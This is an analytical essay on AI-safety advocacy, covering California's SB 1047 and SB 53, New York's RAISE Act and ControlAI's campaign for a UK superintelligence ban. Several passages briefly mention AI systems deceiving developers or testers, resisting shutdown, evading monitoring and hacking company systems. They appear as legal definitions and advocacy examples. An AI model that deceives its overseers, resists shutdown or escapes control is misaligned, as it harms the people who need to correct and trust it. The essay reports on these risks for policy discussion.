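Soares had advised people working on the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules that could prevent it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says a friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that this advice had been wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been a little weaker.

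Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would "entrench the tech incumbents". In Soares's view, such politicians thought advocates were trying to regulate an ordinary young industry for the benefit of its biggest firms. He didn't blame them. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He called this "practically" fishy and said people can often tell.

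This is the signalling model in plain language. But Soares understates the scope of SB 1047 when he says it "more-or-less" required annual safety reports, because it would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The remarks he quotes from Cruz and Vance are about AI regulation but don't mention SB 1047, so they are weak evidence of how people understood the bill.

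Vance's suspicion fits another model better. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who knows which policies are available and chooses one to propose. A decision-maker who can't evaluate the policy may reject a good proposal because the proposer might have chosen it out of self-interest. In the paper's main example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from and the decision-maker can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in 84 percent of cases, but only 34 percent of proposals pass.

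A stricter request would not remove this suspicion, since strict rules can also protect big companies. In the model, both sides can do better when the decision-maker is more likely to understand the proposal. Ali and colleagues say this may explain why activists and lobbyists work so hard to educate regulators. For an AI advocacy group, that would mean explaining the danger it fears as well as the clauses it wants.

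Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Soares in the comments, arguing that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have opposed SB 1047 but supported a stronger version, and said it surely wouldn't have been the AI companies and investors whose lobbying, he thought, had probably persuaded Newsom to veto the bill. He also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was needed.

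Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that described extinction as a looming danger and dealt with it directly, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory. He added that, since Newsom had vetoed the actual bill, one could argue that a different bill would have had a better chance.

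He thought SB 1047 had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad for that conversation, because it implied that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem. Shlegeris thought officials had since become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares gave more credit to people who had spent years speaking bluntly to them, and said staffers had already been receptive in the summer of 2023.

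Shlegeris has the better argument about whether a stronger bill would have passed. Newsom asked for more evidence and complained about strict standards, so a bill about extinction would probably have given him more to object to. Even Soares seems to have thought at the time that a stronger bill had lower odds. His claim about the public conversation could still be true, but a single veto can't settle it. Soares himself says the episode fitted both his view and his friend's.

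### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a bill based on their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They can set their own safety standards, and the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model.

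Legislators weakened this bill too. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue above which the main duties apply to a developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

As the yes-or-no model predicts, Newsom rejected a stricter bill and accepted a milder one from the same senator. But by the time of the second bill, he had his expert report, AI had advanced for another year, and the companies may have wanted to avoid something worse. The comparison suggests that asking for less helped, but it doesn't show how much.

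SB 53 was also more explicit than SB 1047 about loss of control, one of the dangers that worry advocates most. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI "evading the control" of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Its list of incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The sponsors were asking for less than in SB 1047, so advocates can moderate a request without describing the danger more vaguely.

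New York also weakened its bill before it became law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fined repeat offenders up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, such as requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office.

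New York's experience supports both sides. California's law gave Hochul a template she could accept, and New York then added to it, much as Levin would predict. But it also gave her a reason to ask for a weaker bill than the one on her desk. LawAI, a legal research institute, had published a commentary warning that if bills like RAISE and SB 1047 failed, the result would probably be a worse law or none. Both states ended up with laws, but neither law kept the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

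### The promise to ask for more later

Defenders of mild requests often say that these requests are only the first stage. In 2023, people in AI governance told one advocate that the pragmatists privately supported strong regulation and would say so when the time was right. The advocate later concluded that this claim was probably wrong, or at least oversold.

A group that asks for a mild law now and a strict one later needs something to make legislators accept later what they would reject now. The first law might produce alarming evidence, or create an office that can enforce stricter rules. But it can also end the discussion, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI, and opponents can ask them to wait and see how the new rules work. This is most likely when the first law already gives the legislator whose vote decides the outcome what she wanted.

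Starting with a strict request and moving to a milder one also has a drawback. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers but doesn't know what the other side wants. If the other side knows the proposer will retreat after every refusal, it may refuse an acceptable offer to get a milder one.

They found that opening with a mild offer can be better if a refusal would show that the other side wants more. To adapt their example to the 0 to 10 scale, suppose a legislator's ideal is either 4 or 7, and the group wants 10. If the group asks for 8, she accepts in either case. If it asks for 4, she accepts if her ideal is 4. If her ideal is 7, she loses nothing by refusing, because the group will then ask for 10, which is no further from her ideal than 4 is. Asking for 4 first beats asking for 8, on average,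 if the chance that her ideal is 7 is greater than two in three.

In that strategy, the group asks for more after losing the mild request, whereas most AI advocates describe asking for more after winning it. Newsom's veto could have started such a sequence. He said that SB 1047 was too narrow, and its supporters might have returned with a broader bill if they had believed him, but they evidently didn't.

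A group that doesn't know what officials want can also offer several options at once, as in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020). It might offer a legislator a ban, licences, audits and incident reports. She can then see what the group ideally wants and still choose something milder. But she may choose exactly what she prefers, when the group could have pushed her a little further with a single proposal.

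Advocates also disagree about when to make the strict request. The researcher Carl Shulman did not sign the 2023 pause letter, because he wanted to save political capital for a time when a pause would achieve more. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, replied that nobody can time a request so precisely, and that people would warm to a pause as they heard more about it. A third person suggested drafting the law now and asking for a pause to begin when AI reaches an agreed threshold. This would introduce the idea early without demanding an immediate stop, and would make the promise to escalate easier to check.

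PauseAI tried introducing its arguments, rather than its requests, in stages. A member of its global organisation had expected people who joined over other harms to become concerned about extinction risk later. The group shared its material with a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and got no response, and its campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The member now thinks extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI does. One group's failure to recruit is weak evidence about lobbying, but it shows that supporters don't automatically move from the first stage to the second.

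There are few examples of advocates following through on a threat to ask for more. After the SB 1047 veto, some supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the best deal it would ever get and would next face a much harsher bill written by people who disliked technology. Dean Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, which was much closer to Ball's suggestion than to the threatened bill.

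Some groups have asked for more over time. Encode later helped organise the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and ControlAI shifted its campaigning from deepfakes to superintelligence. Neither change shows that the earlier, milder request made the later one easier to win.

SB 53 will soon give its supporters a chance to ask for more. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of reported AI incidents, and a state department must recommend whether to change which developers and models the law covers. If the summaries are alarming, the sponsors can use them to ask again for the audits they gave up. If companies report very little, opponents will probably say the law is working.

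## What happened when advocates spoke plainly

ControlAI's campaign in the British parliament is the closest thing to a test of whether politicians will listen when advocates talk about extinction. The group used the word "extinction" in the first sentence of a short statement and asked lawmakers to endorse the statement under their own names. Many did, but advocates disagree about how much that proves.

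### A statement with "extinction" in it

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126 in person, and only their staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so it wrote to lawmakers cold.

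The statement begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. According to the statement, specialised AI boosts growth and public services, whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

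When ControlAI first showed this text to some MPs and staffers, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits to sometimes believing them. But by December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had signed. According to a review co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a network that works with ControlAI, the total was 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

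This is the campaign's clearest result. People who knew Parliament well made a specific prediction about a specific text, and they were wrong.

The review also reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored ControlAI's emails. It also excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. Even if it applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so dozens of lawmakers probably signed without needing a briefing.

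García Martínez's explanation resembles Granovetter's threshold model. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because signing felt risky when hardly anyone else had. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted.

However, the published totals don't show signatures speeding up. ControlAI collected its first 100 at roughly seven or eight a month, depending on the start date used, and then no more than 25 in the following five months. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125". Staff may have been working on other things by then, since the campaign was moving from collecting signatures to asking supporters to act.

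### What the signatories agreed to

The statement tests candour about risk much more than candour about policy asks, and it isn't a very demanding test of either. Its first sentence reports what other people have said about extinction, so a lawmaker who doubted them could still sign it truthfully. The claim signatories make in their own voice is that superintelligence would threaten security.

The request was also mild. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep the party's promise. A Conservative could sign to point out that the government hadn't kept it.

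ControlAI raised prohibition later. García Martínez writes that as lawmakers came to understand the issue, the conversations could focus more directly on a ban. This is close to the staged approach that defenders of moderation recommend, except that ControlAI was frank about the danger from the start. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a group can warn of extinction while making a modest first request. It provides little evidence about what would have happened if ControlAI had started by asking for a ban.

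García Martínez also found that a frank warning needs to come with a request. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then, she has tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

### From a statement to a ban

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to stop anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Cass agreed with almost all of this, but thought his estimate of five years left to act was optimistic.

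Other peers raised different issues. One was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, and another, who said she began from scepticism, talked about power cuts and undersea cables.

Lord Hunt, who opened the second debate on 29 January, also thanked ControlAI. He called for a moratorium and an international agreement, and pointed out that rival powers had signed arms treaties during the Cold War. A bishop supported him. But one peer thought a moratorium would be impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, another peer had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. This peer suggested an ethics commission instead, and asked the government to consider forcing companies to open their models to safety testing.

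These peers kept listening when extinction came up, although advocates who avoid the subject often fear that politicians will stop. The peers disagreed about remedies in much the same way as the experts do.

The government was not persuaded. The following week it told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation (Westminster Brief, 2026).

ControlAI's supporters then began to propose laws. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had worked with ControlAI on the text, put forward an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could become the first law to define superintelligence, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

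On 8 September Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Its stated purpose is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by prison or large fines, restrict some of the work that leads up to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

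Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's main test, which describes loss of control in legal language. A system meets the test if it could seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Sobel's speech was mostly about sovereignty and security, and he told MPs, "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. But in his PoliticsHome article announcing the bill, he also wrote that experts had repeatedly called superintelligence an extinction risk.

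The government said on the day that the bill was not the "right approach". But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Someone who believes in ambitious requests could see this as a compromise, though the government might equally have been planning those measures anyway.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

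| Step | Request | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, from September 2024 | Binding regulation | 125 lawmakers by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster |
| Amendment, March 2026 | Emergency power to shut down AI systems | 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
| Letter, September 2026 | A ban in Britain and a global agreement | More than 70 MPs and peers |

The letter is a better test of openness about policy requests than the statement, because its signatories explicitly backed a ban. It attracted about three-quarters as many people at Westminster as the much milder statement had by May. Some people, such as the Labour MP John McDonnell, signed both, but others may have signed only one. The stronger request evidently did not lose ControlAI most of its support, at least among people who had been hearing about the issue for months.

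Sobel's bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it is very unlikely to. He introduced it under a procedure that gives backbench MPs a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely get further without government help. Parliament had scheduled its next stage, the second reading, for 13 November. MPs evidently did not debate it then, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

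Burnham's warning at the end of November sounded much like ControlAI's, and García Martínez had briefed the prime minister's office at some point. But Burnham had also consulted the AI Security Institute and company heads, and he stopped far short of proposing a ban.

### How much the signatures prove

By early 2026, 112 lawmakers had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, and Alfour wrote that it had shown other policy groups to be wrong. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and had advised it to talk about current issues instead.

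A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 signatories were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The critic searched for what five randomly chosen signatories had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence, and for the other four the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. The critic doubted that any MP counted AI takeover among their top five issues. Since 33 MPs had just signed a separate motion on AI, the critic suspected that many MPs have a general dislike of the technology and will readily sign something critical of it.

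Alfour replied that he had been arguing only that the experts' warnings about the Overton window were mistaken, not writing an impact report, and that the critic had ignored the 150 briefings and the two debates. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but was still unimpressed, because the Lords has little power and discusses five to ten subjects every working day. The critic also objected that Alfour had attacked people who work on testing AI or strengthening the AI Security Institute, and said he could justify this only by showing that his own method worked better.

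Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. This reader thought information might be enough to get politicians to do the first kind, but that they would need to be persuaded of a whole worldview before they did the second. Alfour replied that he wanted a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The objection is fair, and he had answered it poorly in advance by saying that anyone whose first thought was "signing a statement isn't regulation" should ask themselves why they were looking for reasons to discount the evidence.

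Alfour is right about the narrower point, and the events of 2026 gave some support to his larger one. The campaign moved on to harder actions, as he had said it would. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the only MP in the critic's sample who had spoken about superintelligence, led the Commons debate in November. By May, about 46 MPs, or 7 percent of the House, had signed. That is more than the critic counted but still a small minority, and only a few of the signatories have visibly made AI a priority.

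lgonza's review tries to answer the question of whether 125 signatures is a lot, by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It concludes that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources. The review admits to a conflict of interest, since ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and commented on a draft.

Its ranking depends partly on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, ControlAI looks less unusual:

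| Campaign | What MPs endorsed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |

The other two campaigns had a much easier start. When Zero Hour launched, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, friendly newspapers and a public that already wanted a referendum. When ControlAI began, hardly any British politician had said anything about superintelligence, and about three people did most of its work in Parliament. Matching Zero Hour's pace in those conditions is an achievement, though not a record.

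None of these comparisons shows whether candour helped. To test that, ControlAI would have needed to offer some randomly chosen lawmakers a statement about AI security that did not mention extinction. Even then, with 160 meetings split equally between the two statements, the difference in signing rates would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

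Developments in AI were also changing politicians' minds. García Martínez names two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, and expects both to matter more over time. By November 2026, Lake could point to AI systems that had hacked into companies and government systems. Lawmakers who signed in 2026 might therefore have refused the same text in 2023.

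ControlAI can't take all the credit for these views, because several organisations were promoting them at the same time. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked PauseAI, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). That same month, Sobel told LabourList readers that he had signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition.

The campaign also didn't give ControlAI anything close to the industry's access to ministers. lgonza's review found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers, so this doesn't show that ministers refused to meet it because it was blunt. But the campaign offers little evidence about whether an organisation that depends on regular meetings with ministers would lose them by speaking frankly.

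### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the same approach to other countries. Its director, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported in March that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in all. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee per country, the combined number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

Canada has gone furthest. By May, ControlAI's employee there had met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who are among the bluntest people in the field, testified about extinction. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign for a prohibition. If it publishes how many lawmakers sign after a first meeting, comparing the results with Britain's will be a fairer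 test of how well candid policy asks work than anything available now.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. These figures don't measure commitments, but like the Center for AI Policy's record, they suggest that a group can speak frankly and still get meetings with congressional offices.

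In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill to ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Sanders' meeting with Soares and Yudkowsky in February may have encouraged him, but he was already a critic of the AI companies, and alarming reports about AI agents were in the news. Out-Law thought the bill was unlikely to make progress because it went against the policy of the Trump administration and the Republicans who then controlled Congress.

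Some British supporters of a ban are harder to dismiss as long-standing critics of big business. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that superintelligence could "extinguish humanity" and that no state has an interest in letting anyone build it. He thought this shared interest might be the best available basis for international cooperation.

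### What the public responds to

A lawmaker in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour. Most voters will see no more than a headline.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with a total of 10,800 adults in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harm it was already doing, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were generally much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms.

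The experiments' results partly answer the complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. People can worry about both at once, but a legislature has limited time and may pass one law instead of another. The experiments also measured only concern, and a campaign needs people who will act on it.

On that measure, messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs and children in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the message test described earlier. The two findings are compatible, because a warning can make someone more afraid of AI without showing them anything they could act on. A parent who hears about chatbots and children, by contrast, knows whom to complain to.

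Some advocates conclude that they should not open with extinction. They reason that a stranger who hears about it first has to accept several unfamiliar ideas at once: that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that they might succeed soon, and that nobody could control it. The stranger may dismiss the speaker as a crank before hearing any evidence. These advocates think it is better to begin with something that has already happened, such as an AI system deceiving its testers or hacking a company, and work up to extinction.

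This advice is about which risk to raise first, so an advocate can follow it without concealing anything as long as they eventually bring up extinction. But a press release or a 30-second advertisement may end before mentioning extinction, so the audience hears only about a milder risk.

ControlAI's experience partly supports the advice. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without being programmed to. She also chooses examples to suit each listener. But her statement mentions extinction in its first sentence, and more than 100 politicians signed it. Starting with extinction may do less harm when the warning comes from Nobel Prize winners and a staff member is there to explain it.

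ControlAI has also persuaded members of the public to contact their lawmakers about superintelligence. By its own count, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain have done so through its website, sending over 160,000 messages. Those people chose to take part, so the figure doesn't show how an average voter would react. In Britain, meetings worked far better than emails, more than 10,000 of which led to an estimated five to ten signatures from parliamentarians.

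### A blunt book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion plainly in the title and call for an international halt. The book therefore combines candour about the risk with candour about the policy they want, which ControlAI's statement did not.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, and newspapers that rarely discussed superintelligence reviewed it. The Guardian's reviewer took its argument seriously. Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was headlined *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, a version of the complaint that such warnings are advertising for the industry. The book's bluntness did not stop it from getting attention. Its sales are weaker evidence that it persuaded people, because many buyers already follow the subject, and some people buy a book with a title like that to argue with it.

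In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares reported that he and Yudkowsky had approached seven national security professionals about their forthcoming book and that five had strongly endorsed it. He took this as a sign that serious people respond well to a frank account of the danger.

Five out of seven is a high proportion, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from national security professionals, the true rate of endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. They were not chosen at random, since authors usually send a manuscript to people they expect to like it, and those who agree to read one about human extinction are probably already curious about the subject.

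Endorsing the book doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended its proposals for serious consideration while saying he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction. His comment is still useful to candid advocates because it shows that a former senior official could disagree with a very blunt warning without thinking less of the people who gave it.

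### The 2026 midterms

Elections might have provided a harder test, because campaign groups had to choose which message to spend money on and then see how people voted. García Martínez noted that Silicon Valley companies and investors were preparing to put up to $200 million into two political funds before the US midterms of November 2026, to unseat politicians they thought too unfriendly to AI.

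Transformer's analysis of the results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results don't show whether candidates did better when their backers talked about extinction or when they talked about jobs, children or electricity bills, so they don't support either side of the argument over candour.
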